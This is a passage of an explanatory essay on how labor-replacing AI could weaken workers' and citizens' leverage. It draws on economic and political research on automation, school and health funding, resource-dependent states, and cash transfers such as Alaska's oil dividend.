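Other forecasts disagree about who stays essential:

| Forecast | Whose work AI takes first | Who stays essential for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson | Office workers who deal in information | People who look after local matters, and a few people at the top |
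| Drago and Laine | Junior office staff | Executives, and manual workers |
| Gans | Clerical workers | Lawyers, doctors and managers with good judgment |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People whose tasks need little judgment or dexterity | Teachers, health workers and skilled tradespeople |
| Restrepo | People whose work takes the least compute to replicate | People whose work takes the most |

The main disagreement is over whether professional judgment will still be needed. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that AI is better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because an automated system must be nearly flawless, while an adviser can be useful despite mistakes. This argument fits unreliable AI but gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. Myerson's caretakers are harder to replace with software, but robots could still replace them.

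Essential workers also have leverage only over the people who need them. Most caretakers look after ordinary people, so if home-care workers strike, their elderly clients suffer, but a ruler who lives on AI revenue loses little. Electricians who keep data centers running could hurt that ruler much more. Displaced office workers would also compete for caretaking jobs, making each caretaker easier to replace. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) similarly find in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* that crowding into a narrow set of tasks drives wage inequality, while thinly staffed tasks become bottlenecks.

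### When only a few people can say no

A company can split its workforce by giving raises to the people it still needs. Suppose 100 employees earn $60,000 each, and AI can replace 80 of them for $1 million a year, saving the company $3.8 million a year. The other 20 could halt operations by striking. The company can offer them a 50% raise, which costs $600,000 a year, and still save $3.2 million a year. Each of the 20 would have to turn down $30,000 a year to protect their colleagues. Some would, but that is a lot for a union to ask of its members.

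Rules that protect jobs can cause a similar split. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that forbidding employers to break up a job can save the top job but eliminate the less expert one whose workers used to do the automated task.

Selectorate theory, from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, describes how a similar narrowing affects a government. To stay in power, a ruler must satisfy the people whose support they need, called the winning coalition. Rulers can give these supporters private rewards, such as cash and contracts, or public goods that benefit everyone, such as clinics. Private rewards get more expensive as the coalition grows, while a public good costs about the same however many supporters use it.

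Suppose a ruler can spend $1 billion either on clinics worth $200 a year to every citizen or on cash for the supporters whose loyalty the ruler needs. Split among 5 million supporters, the cash would come to $200 each, so a larger group would prefer the clinics and a smaller one the cash. If AI reduced the number of officials, soldiers and managers whom the ruler must keep loyal from 6 million to 500,000, the cash would rise from about $167 to $2,000 each. The ruler would then have reason to choose cash over clinics, even with the same amount of money as before.

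In the theory, a ruler can also keep a small coalition loyal for less money if its members are easy to replace from a large pool of candidates. The few technicians who run an automated state would be harder to replace, so they could demand more. But they would probably demand it for themselves rather than for the public, since the ruler could give each of them a private doctor.

In selectorate theory, a ruler's coalition is the group whose political support the ruler needs, so it doesn't automatically shrink when AI replaces workers. In a democracy, the coalition is roughly half the voters, and it stays that size as long as officials and soldiers respect election results. The evidence for the theory is also disputed. In 2008, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalyzed the data from *The Logic of Political Survival* and found that much of the apparent effect of coalition size disappeared once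 they properly accounted for democracy itself.

### Designing AI that needs people

In a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI researchers should stop aiming to imitate humans. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, he writes, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no antibiotics or aircraft, because most progress comes from doing things people couldn't do before. He also argues that workers whom machines complement are still indispensable and can claim a share of the gains, while workers whom machines replace depend on whoever controls the machines. He calls this a trap because people without economic leverage also lack the political power to change their situation.

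Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that a technology helps workers only if their skills are both needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

They sort technologies into five kinds. Some make workers better at their existing tasks, some make machines better at theirs, some automate tasks, some let less expert people do experts' work, and some create new tasks. Only the last kind clearly raises the value of human skills. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

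They illustrate this with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One tells an untrained person which screws to turn, so airlines would have no reason to keep paying mechanics' wages. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also helps novices compete with them. A third trains mechanics to repair spacecraft, a field with few existing experts to undercut.

These differences can depend on how an employer uses a tool. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an AI assistant that guides custodial workers with disabilities through their tasks, but they suspect it is technically much like the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that he can't tell from their paper what pro-worker AI is. His complaint is fair, because a policy subsidizing it would need a definition that a company couldn't meet just by describing its software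 differently. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* also proposes correcting the tax code's bias toward machines, giving workers more say and protecting their expertise as intellectual property. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests that benchmarks scoring how well people and AI perform together could steer developers.

Drago and Laine's program, which they call diffusion, aims to spread AI as widely as possible. Its first stage favors tools that leave a person in charge, including software that small businesses can train on their own local knowledge. They point out that a chief executive is useful even if someone else in the company does each part of the job better. *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that people can't stay useful in this way forever, but argues that a few extra years would let more of them acquire skills, businesses and a share of the AI economy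 while governments still have a reason to listen to them.

In the second stage, each person would have AI agents trained to follow that person's goals and judgment. The agents would earn money for their user, and the state would tax the user's income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or running companies.

The price of AI could defeat this plan. They worry about a system that costs around $20,000 a year, which a company would pay to replace an employee but few individuals could afford. The second stage also gives people less leverage than it seems. If an agent has learned its user's judgment, the user owns something valuable but no longer has to do anything, and withholding the agent matters only if other people's agents can't do the same work.

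There may also be less time than they expected. In 2025 they estimated that AI would need almost seven years to reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month, assuming that the length of task AI could handle would double about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for cyber tasks alone at 4.7 months. If software tasks in general kept that pace, the estimate would fall from almost seven years to less than five.

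### Evidence from workplaces

Recent evidence shows AI both helping and replacing workers, often by changing who can do a job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They distinguished automation of a job's easier parts, which raises the expertise it requires, from automation of its harder parts. Only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses. The scores they used measure which tasks AI could speed up, so the study can't show that employers had automated those tasks.

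In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant that suggested replies helped agents solve about 15% more problems per hour. Novices improved most, while the best agents gained little. This is good for novices and customers, but it reduces experienced agents' leverage, since an employer can replace them with newer agents who use the assistant.

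Acemoglu and colleagues describe a clearer success in China, where delivery workers often have to phone customers to get into a building. One platform added a chatbot that converted between speech and text for workers with hearing impairments. The chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews between these workers and their colleagues, whom they went on to outperform. Because it removed an obstacle and left the job's main task to the workers, this case is weak evidence about tools that can also do the main task.

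Businesses that build AI into their own software mostly use it to hand over whole tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 classified 77% of such use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat app. Companies tend to build such software for tasks they can hand over completely, so these figures don't measure how many jobs AI replaced.

If only a few steps of a job are still done by people, those steps may soon be automated too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and that it is more likely to do a step if it already does an adjacent one. A job is safer if the steps AI can do are scattered among steps it can't.

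### Competition from cheaper machines

Designing AI to work with people doesn't stop a competitor from using AI that works without them. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and uses $10,000 of AI, while AI alone could do the same work for $90,000. The employer keeps the worker because the pair costs less. If the price of AI alone falls to $40,000, keeping the worker costs $30,000 a year more than a rival pays for AI alone. The human contribution can also shrink. In the mid-2000s, people working with chess programs could beat the best programs playing alone, but within about a decade people added little.

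AI can replace workers without getting better at individual tasks. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), teams of AI systems can cut costs through scale alone, though people can still keep jobs that AI does better if their labor is cheap enough.

This objection assumes that companies automate for efficiency, but Acemoglu and colleagues argue that they also do it to weaken their workers. Suppose a company's output is worth $100 million and it pays its employees $50 million, $20 million more than they could earn elsewhere. If it replaces them with machines that cost $35 million and produce only $95 million of output, its profit rises from $50 million to $60 million. But society loses $5 million of output and spends $35 million on machines to replace work that was worth $30 million elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that companies target tasks whose workers earn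 such a premium. Workers who use their leverage successfully therefore give their employer a reason to automate their jobs first.

Preventing this kind of automation would preserve leverage and make the economy more productive, so it is the easiest case for governments to act on. If a government tried to prevent automation that really is cheaper, its companies would be at a competitive disadvantage that grew as AI improved. Diffusion and pro-worker design could therefore extend the period in which people are needed, but they can't make it permanent if AI eventually does everything more cheaply.

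### Work kept by rule or subsidy

Governments could instead pay employers to keep people or require a human to do certain jobs. This would preserve incomes but not much leverage, as with the surplus clerks in Gulf ministries. Suppose a worker earns $60,000, AI would do the job for $40,000, and the state pays the employer the $20,000 difference. If the worker goes on strike, the employer can use AI at no extra cost and the state saves $20,000.

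A legal requirement for human approval can be stronger. If the law requires a judge's signature on every prison sentence, judges can stop the courts from imprisoning people by refusing to sign, even if AI could write the judgments. But a government that controls the legislature can repeal the requirement, so the judges' leverage depends on whether voters, courts and officials would let it.

Protected jobs would at least preserve the workplaces and union dues that help people to act together, even if a refusal did little damage.

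## Whether states would still pay for schools and health care

Drago and Laine claim that a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no reason to fund schools. Whether they are right depends partly on why states began funding schools, which scholars dispute.

### Schools for skilled workers

Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that factory owners came to support public schooling because skilled workers made their machines more profitable. Poor families couldn't borrow to pay for school, and few employers would pay because a trained worker could leave for a competitor. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the 1860s that manufacturers who set up schools would be doing it so that "others may reap the benefit". Owners therefore wanted the state to pay, even if they bore much of the cost.

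A simplified version of their model shows when owners want schools. Suppose an economy has savings of B per worker to divide between machines and schooling. An unschooled worker supplies one unit of skill, and each unit spent on schooling adds another. Output per worker is

machines^α × skill^(1 − α)

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of machines. Owners and workers each get a fixed share, so both want the split that makes output largest. It puts this much into schooling, or nothing if the result is negative:

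(1 − α) × B − α

If workers get two thirds of output, owners want to spend nothing on schools until total savings, B, reach 0.5. When B is 2, they want to spend 1, or half of all savings. If AI then cut the workers' share to 20%, owners would want to spend nothing. But if AI also made the economy five times richer, raising B to 10, they would want to spend 1.2, which is more than before but only 12% of savings. In this model, as long as the workers' share is above zero, owners will want to fund schools once savings are large enough. Galor and Moav's account therefore doesn't imply that school funding ends as soon as AI lowers wages.

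English history fits the model fairly well. In 1841 fewer than 5% of male workers had jobs that strictly required reading, and in 1855 only 11% of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school. British manufacturers then performed badly at the Paris Exhibition of 1867, and industrialists attributed this to better schools abroad. Parliament took responsibility for elementary schooling in 1870, and 74% of children were enrolled by 1900. Working-class men did not become the majority of voters in most industrial counties until 1884, so their votes can't explain the 1870 law.

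Galor and Moav also studied how 455 members of Parliament voted on a 1902 law that created state secondary schools. Members from counties with more skilled employment were more likely to support it. Accounting for party reduced the effect by more than a third and left it only weakly significant. Their measure of skilled employment also includes banking, shops and the professions, so it may partly reflect middle-class parents who wanted secondary schools for their own children.

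Landowners had less use for educated workers than mill owners did. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008) found in *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions* that concentrated land ownership held back education spending in the early twentieth-century United States. If AI companies need few skilled people, their owners' interests will be closer to those of the landowners than to those of the mill owners.

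### Schools for obedience

Galor and Moav acknowledge that Prussia, France and other countries started public schools before they industrialized, for reasons such as religion, social control and military efficiency. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, Paglayan (2021) uses data from 109 countries over 200 years to show that mass primary schooling often came before democracy too. In Europe and Latin America, central governments began to intervene in primary schooling an average of 107 years before democratization and made it compulsory an average of 52 years before. In three quarters of the countries that democratized, most children already had access to primary school. Democracy tended to expand secondary schooling there, which makes sense if the typical voter already had access to primary school.

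Officials in Prussia and France wrote about using schools to teach poor children loyalty and obedience, and some rulers warned that schools should not help these children rise in society. In later work on Europe and Latin America, Paglayan found that after civil wars that set the masses against the state, primary enrollment eventually rose by about 11 percentage points from a prewar rate of about 20%. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. *Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of conflict and democracy*, a summary of her 2024 book, attributes mass schooling in the West mainly to elites' fear of the masses.

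A review in Education Next (2025) objects that most of the data in Paglayan's book come from Europe and Latin America and that the United States may be different. It notes that American reformers such as Frederick Douglass and Jane Addams campaigned for public schools for reasons other than keeping the poor quiet. Governments can also want both obedient citizens and skilled workers. Paglayan describes how the Soviet Union and China expanded primary schools partly to train industrial workers.

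On Paglayan's account, rulers would still have a reason to keep schools open if skills lost their economic value, especially if they feared a large jobless population. But they would have little reason to teach anything difficult. Across countries, she found almost no correlation between how long young people stay in school and how many do well in math. Rulers might also replace schools as a means of control if surveillance or AI-written propaganda worked better and cost less.

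Governments have similar motives for funding health care. During the Boer War, the British army rejected many volunteers as unfit, and the resulting alarm helped persuade Parliament to allow free school meals in 1906. An army of drones would not need healthy recruits, but fear of revolt, which led to Oman's clinics, could still give governments a reason to fund care.

### How resource-rich states spend their money

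A ruler who lives on rents may have reason not to educate people. *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, by Cabrales and Hauk, models politicians who want to keep resource income for themselves but face elections and the threat of revolution. In the model, education makes revolution more attractive to citizens because they would manage the resource better if they seized it.

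Suppose oil is worth 100 to the government, but poorly educated rebels could get only 40 from it and well-educated rebels 80. If rebels lost nothing by revolting and always won, the ruler would have to give citizens 40 to prevent a revolt if they were poorly educated and 80 if they were well educated. A ruler with weak institutions and little electoral competition therefore keeps schooling low. Where institutions are strong, an opposition party could run the industry about as well as the government, so both have to compete for votes by offering education that benefits the public.

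Cabrales and Hauk compared oil and gas rents with schooling in 59 countries in 2000. Higher rents went with fewer years of schooling among adults in the 39 countries with worse institutions, and with more years in the other 20. They report similar results for other years but call the evidence preliminary, and they chose the dividing line between good and bad institutions that best fit the data. When they used another measure of institutions, five countries, including South Korea and Poland, moved to the better group. The negative association in the worse group hardly changed, but the positive association in the better group shrank by about a third.

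The model may not carry over to AI. If AI ran the main industries, education would give rebels less of an advantage in managing them, so schooling would be less dangerous to a ruler as well as less useful.

Studies of government budgets mostly find that resource-dependent states spend less on education. In *Is there a Natural Resource Curse on Education Spending?*, Cockx and Francken used data from 140 countries between 1995 and 2009 and found that dependence lowered public education spending as a share of GDP, mainly because of resources concentrated in a few places, such as oil fields and mines. They found the same pattern for health spending in *Extending the concept of the resource curse* (2014). In *Natural resource wealth and public social spending in the Middle East*, they found lower spending on both even after allowing for institutional quality.

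Measuring spending as a share of GDP can exaggerate neglect. If a country spends $2 billion on schools and oil raises its GDP from $40 billion to $50 billion, the share falls from 5% to 4%, even though schools still get the same amount. Greater resource dependence can also go with higher education spending. *How does natural resource dependence affect public education spending?* reports this pattern across China's 31 provinces, though a province can't set its own policy as freely as a country can.

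Autocracy seems to affect what governments spend money on. In *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, Endrikat (2017) found that the combination of autocracy and resource dependence reduced education spending and slightly raised spending on social protection, which includes pensions and benefits. The social protection result is weak, but it suggests that rulers living on AI income might give people money while neglecting their schools. Endrikat also describes a study of 125 countries in which Kotera and Okada found that democratization raised spending on both education and health.

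### People who already bring in no money

Rich countries already spend heavily on people who no longer work. Public pensions cost OECD countries nearly 8% of GDP on average, and support for people who are ill or disabled costs about another 2%. Together this is about twice what their governments spend on schools and universities. In 2020 Americans aged 65 and over were 17% of the population but accounted for 37% of spending on personal health care. The economist Eric French and colleagues compared nine places in 2017 and found that care in the last year of life took between 8.5% of health spending in the United States and 11.2% in Taiwan.

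Some governments pay more for the same health gain when the patient is dying. From 2009 to 2022 the body that assesses medicines for England's health service usually accepted treatments that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained. For drugs that extended the lives of people with less than about two years to live, it accepted around £50,000. Few of those patients would work again, so expected tax revenue can't explain the higher limit.

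Votes explain part of social spending, since pensioners vote at high rates and organize well. But Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889 under Bismarck, who wanted to draw workers away from socialism and answered to the Kaiser rather than to parliament. In 2004 the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies and non-democracies had similar social spending after accounting for differences such as income and the age of the population.

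Workers would resist a pension cut even if retirees couldn't vote. The cut would force many workers to support their parents, and workers also expect to grow old themselves.

Past contributions also help protect pensions, because workers who pay into a pension system expect the state to keep its promise. Breaking that promise to today's retirees would also make current workers less willing to contribute. In the United States, the average retired worker received about $2,070 a month from Social Security in January 2026. The basic federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, which doesn't depend on contributions, was at most $994 a month.

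China shows how little people may get without votes or a formal record of contributions. Its basic pension for farmers and others outside formal employment averaged about 220 yuan ($31) a month in 2023, while retired urban employees averaged more than 3,000 yuan. Many of those farmers worked all their lives, and the state taxed their harvests until 2006.

These cases refute the claim that states invest only in people who earn them money, but not Drago and Laine's full argument, which also counts votes and threats as reasons to invest. These groups also depend on a large working population that pays for their care and has its own reasons to defend it. If most adults stopped working, retirees and disabled people would lose many of their working allies and compete with far more people for public money.

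### Cutting investment before AI takes the jobs

Companies and individuals may stop investing in skills years before AI makes those skills obsolete, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Companies spend less on training because they expect to automate the work, and individuals study less because they expect lower rewards. The money goes to AI instead, which speeds up automation and seems to confirm their expectations.

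Suppose a degree costs $100,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $15,000 a year. Ignoring interest, a student who thinks the higher pay will last 30 years expects to gain $350,000. One who thinks AI will end it after five years expects to lose $25,000 and has no financial reason to enroll, even if no AI can do the job yet. If many students decided not to enroll, though, employers would run short of graduates and have to pay them more, which would draw some students back. The cycle that Kulveit and colleagues describe takes hold only if AI fills the shortage first.

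Governments have to plan even further ahead. A child who starts school at 5 in 2026 will reach 18 in 2039 and may not finish university until the early 2040s. A finance minister who expects AI to do most paid work by then could conclude today that primary schools will no longer earn back their cost. Kulveit and colleagues apply their argument only to companies and individuals, but a government that funded schools only for their economic return would face the same incentive. Most governments also fund schools because parents demand them.

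Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchy. Total US college enrollment grew slightly in fall 2025. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that computer science enrollment across the University of California fell 6%, after falling 3% the year before. It grew only at the San Diego campus, which had introduced an AI major. Students seem to be changing subjects, partly because technology companies have cut hiring, but there is little sign that they are giving up on education.

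The evidence on employer training is also mixed. According to a government survey, British employers spent about £53 billion on training in 2024, around 10% less than in 2022 after inflation. But spending per worker had already been falling for more than a decade. In a World Economic Forum survey published in 2025, 77% of employers planned to train staff to work with AI, and 41% planned to cut staff where AI could do their work.

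Budgets don't yet show states cutting back on schools and health care because of AI. Education's share of public spending in OECD countries fell from 10.9% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2022, before companies had adopted tools like ChatGPT. China, which is investing heavily in AI, made the last year of preschool free in 2025, partly to encourage people to have children.

The clearest cut is to US health care, where a 2025 law will leave an estimated 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. Congress passed the law largely to help pay for tax cuts. From January 2027, it will also require many adults on Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people, to spend 80 hours a month on work or approved alternatives such as study or volunteering. A rule like this would become much harsher if AI eliminated jobs, because people could lose their health care soon after losing their work.

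### A tax on AI to pay for education

Myerson argues that companies may prefer AI to training even when training would produce more, because trained employees can demand higher wages. Suppose training a worker costs $10,000 and adds $24,000 of output, but the company has to give her a $12,000 raise to stop a competitor from hiring her, so it gains $2,000. If $10,000 of AI adds only $17,000 of output, the company gains $7,000 and chooses AI. With a $2,000 tax on the AI and a $4,000 subsidy for training, the company would gain $6,000 from training and $5,000 from AI, so it would train the worker.

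Myerson's tax on AI would subsidize education generally, and he thinks communities that lose many jobs may need the money most. Children there could grow up without seeing adults do work they might one day do themselves. But making education cheaper does not ensure that it leads to a job. If AI eventually did nearly all paid work, the case for the subsidy would depend on Myerson's other reason, that people may not want to live in a society with less human intelligence.

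## Political power of people who live on public payments or own shares in AI wealth

If AI eliminated most wages, many people would live on state payments such as pensions and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to give the state leverage over them. But older Americans already live largely on public money, and politicians fear few groups of voters more. Whether a payment makes people dependent or powerful seems to depend mostly on whether officials can withhold it from particular people.

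### Payments that officials can withhold

The Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000 while holding regular elections. In *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argues that many Mexicans who disliked the party voted for it because it punished districts that elected its opponents. Between 1989 and 1994, the PRI's main anti-poverty program spent about 1.2% of GDP a year on things like water, electricity and schools. Places that voted for the PRI got much more per person than places that voted for another party. The World Bank's World Development Report for 2004 cites an estimate that the program cut poverty by only about 3%, and that spreading the same money across the whole population would have cut it by 13%.

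The threat worked because each town faced it alone. If every town had voted against the PRI at once, Mexico would have had a new government, but a town that did so by itself lost its water project while the PRI still governed the country.

A simple inequality shows when this kind of threat keeps people quiet. They gain on average from openly backing the opposition if

w × G > (1 − w) × q × T

where w is the chance that the opposition wins, G is what its victory would be worth to them, T is the payment they get from the state, and q is the chance that officials cut them off if the opposition loses.

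Suppose the opposition's chance of winning, w, is 30%, and each person's gain if it wins, G, is $4,000 a year. Someone who gets $1,500 a year on top of her wages gains on average from backing the opposition, even if she is certain to lose the payment after a defeat, because her expected gain is $1,200 and her expected loss is $1,050. Someone who lives on $20,000 a year from the state gains on average only if the chance of being cut off after a defeat is below about 9%. In practice, people have even less reason to take the risk, since each of them can stay quiet and hope that others back the opposition.

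Labor-replacing AI would increase T for most of the population and could also increase q. The PRI punished whole towns partly because the ballot was secret and only the town's total was public. A government that used AI to read people's messages, and paid them through digital accounts, could stop one critic's payment without stopping her neighbors' payments.

Public salaries can have a similar effect. In *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020), Bryn Rosenfeld used surveys with employment histories from 27 post-communist countries. Under autocracy, people who had made their careers in the state sector supported democracy less, especially if they were professionals. In Russia, professionals with state jobs were also less likely to join the 2011–2012 protests against election fraud. Rosenfeld checked whether people who already disliked democracy had chosen state jobs, and concluded that this didn't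 explain the result. Fear may not fully explain it either, because a well-paid state doctor might expect a democratic government to cut her job.

### Payments that people can count on

In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell describes how Social Security pensions made older Americans unusually active in politics. They were not especially active in the early 1950s, when benefits were small and many retired people had none. As benefits grew, more people could afford to retire, which gave them free time as well as money. They also had a shared interest that politicians and groups like AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, could organize around.

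Richer people are usually more active in politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to write to officials about Social Security, because more of their income depended on it. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early, and about a week later the Senate voted 96–0 against the idea.

In the inequality above, these pensioners had a large T but a q close to zero. An official couldn't cut off a pensioner for writing an angry letter, so depending on a pension gave people a reason to speak up. Pensioners had also worked for their pensions, and most of the public thought they deserved them. People who have never worked might get less sympathy.

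The political scientist Joe Soss compared two American programs in 1999. Poor mothers on welfare dealt with caseworkers who could question them and cut their benefits. Many concluded that complaining was useless or risky, and came to see government in general the same way. People on disability insurance, which works by fixed rules, didn't draw that lesson. Recipients of the two programs also differ in other ways, including their work history, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the programs' design caused the difference.

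In 1997, Mexico started a new program that chose poor households by formula and paid mothers whose children attended school and health checks. The government randomly chose which villages joined first. Ana De La O reported in 2013 that villages enrolled longer had higher turnout in the 2000 election and gave the governing PRI more votes. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera reanalyzed the experiment in 2020 and found no effect on turnout or PRI votes. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000, but that loss can't be attributed to one program.

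In an experiment in the dry northeast of Brazil, Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler and colleagues studied households that had received rainwater cisterns by lottery. Families with a cistern asked local politicians for fewer favors, and mayors seeking re-election got fewer votes from them. A mayor who had sent water trucks to his supporters could no longer pressure these families by threatening to withhold water.

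Fixed benefit rules don't protect people if a legislature can add political conditions to them. Ephram Nestor paid into Social Security for 19 years and began drawing a pension in 1955. The government deported him the next year because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and he lost his pension under a 1954 law. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the law five to four, finding that workers' contributions gave them no property right to their benefits.

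### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an equal cash dividend from its oil wealth every year since 1982. Because everyone gets the dividend by right, officials can't easily withhold it from a critic.

In 1976 Alaska voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The Legislature can't spend the fund's principal, the money paid in, without another amendment. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the aims were to save for the future and prevent wasteful spending of the oil money. The Legislature chose to share some of the investment income with residents. Its first plan gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982, so everyone got the same $1,000.

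A formula set the dividend from then on. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion a year for five years, the dividends would total about $2.6 billion, or about $4,400 each for 600,000 people. Alaskans defended the arrangement in a 1999 advisory vote, when 83% opposed spending the fund's earnings on government.

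Falling oil prices ended this arrangement. In 2016 Alaska's Legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it, and residents got $1,022 each. Three current and former legislators sued, arguing that the formula took effect without a yearly vote. The court ruled against them in 2017, so the Legislature must now approve every dividend, and the governor can veto it. The ruling removed the guaranteed payout that Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) attributes to Alaska's laws.

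The formula is still law. Alaska Public Media (2017) calculated that it would have paid each resident about $2,350 in 2017, but residents got $1,100. Following it in fiscal 2026 would have cost $2.58 billion, according to NASBO, an association of state budget officers. That is very roughly $4,000 a person, but the Legislature paid $1,000.

Voters responded in 2018 by electing Mike Dunleavy, a Republican who had promised the full dividend and repayment of what residents had lost. To afford this, he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending in 2019, including a large part of the state university's budget, and opponents began a campaign to recall him. The Legislature kept setting dividends below the full amount. KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026) explains that a governor can cut an item in the budget but can't increase one. The governor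 could therefore halve the dividend alone in 2016, but restoring it required the Legislature. In 2026 the state House rejected the full dividend by 23 votes to 17, according to McCabe, a legislator who campaigns for it.

Dividends have been larger in election years since 2020, as Chilkat Valley News points out:

| Election year | Dividend | Following year | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | 2023 | $1,312 |
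| 2024 | $1,702 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | | |

These figures include extra payments for energy costs. The pattern suggests voters still have some influence over the amount, but wars also pushed up oil prices in 2022 and 2026. KTOO reports that legislators expected a $500 million deficit in 2026 until the Iran war erased it.

The cuts have probably lasted because paying the dividend leaves less money for everything else the state does. Chilkat Valley News reports that the fund now pays for 50 to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, and Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980. A $1,000 cut to the dividend costs a family of four $4,000 whether it is rich or poor, whereas an income tax would cost well-paid people much more. Alaskans who want good schools and low taxes therefore have a reason to accept a smaller dividend. The Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won 50.8%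 of the vote in the election to replace Dunleavy, whose term is ending (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). Like Dunleavy, he will need the Legislature's approval to pay a larger dividend.

Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's principal for fifty years, since spending it requires approval from two thirds of each house and a majority of voters. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* notes that a simple majority of legislators can spend the accumulated earnings, so residents' share of the fund's income has no constitutional protection.

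### Iran's cash payments

Iran's government cut its cash payments without voting to do so. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept far below cost, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei estimated that the payment equaled about 29% of the median household's income.

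Iran's government never tied the payment to prices. At 20% inflation a fixed payment loses half its value in less than four years, and Iran's inflation was often higher. By late 2019 the 455,000 rials were worth about $4 at the market exchange rate. Because inflation reduced the payment's value, the government did not have to announce a cut that people could organize against.

In November 2019 Iran's government raised fuel prices again and promised new payments to 60 million people. Protests broke out across the country, and security forces killed at least 304 people by Amnesty International's count. The promise of cash was unlikely to calm people who had watched inflation shrink the value of the last payment. US Social Security has risen automatically with prices since 1975, so an American government that wants to cut it has to do so openly.

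### Who can take ownership away

Many people who worry about AI want citizens to own part of the wealth, since an owner has a stronger legal claim than someone on benefits. The protection depends on the form of ownership:

| What citizens have | Who can take it away | What citizens can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A payment set in each year's budget | A majority of legislators, or a governor with a veto | Nothing |
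| A fund protected by the constitution | Whoever can amend the constitution, though a simple majority may control the income | Nothing |
| Shares in personal accounts | Legislators, by changing the law | Their investment, if they can sell |
| Shares with votes | Legislators, and larger shareholders can outvote them | Approval of company decisions |
| Computing power | Legislators, and whoever runs the data center | Part of the economy's output |

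Personal accounts are not always safe from elected governments that need money. In late 2010, Hungary's government told about three million people with private pension funds that they would lose the right to build up a state pension unless they transferred their savings to the state, and about 97% complied. Argentina had taken over its private pension accounts outright in 2008.

People can also sell their shares. Russia gave every citizen a privatization voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed. When the United States settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971, it gave them shares in new regional and village companies and banned sales for twenty years. Congress later made the ban last until a company's shareholders vote to lift it. Alaska Natives still own these companies and elect their boards.

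Votes are worth little if founders hold special shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls around 60% of the votes.

Owning computing power is different because citizens could withhold something the economy needs. In 2024 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, suggested giving everyone a portion of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. Suppose AI does nearly all work and citizens own 40% of the country's computing power. If they all switched it off, output would fall by about 40%. Their threat to do so would be as strong as the threat of the general strike described at the start, even though their labor would be worth almost nothing.

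But the owners would need to be able to shut off their computing power themselves. A government can't easily make millions of strikers work well, but it can send police to a data center and keep the machines running. If citizens' computing power were just an entry in a cloud company's records, the company could ignore their instructions. Small computers in people's homes would be harder to seize, but they are much less efficient, and their owners would still depend on chip makers and the electricity grid.

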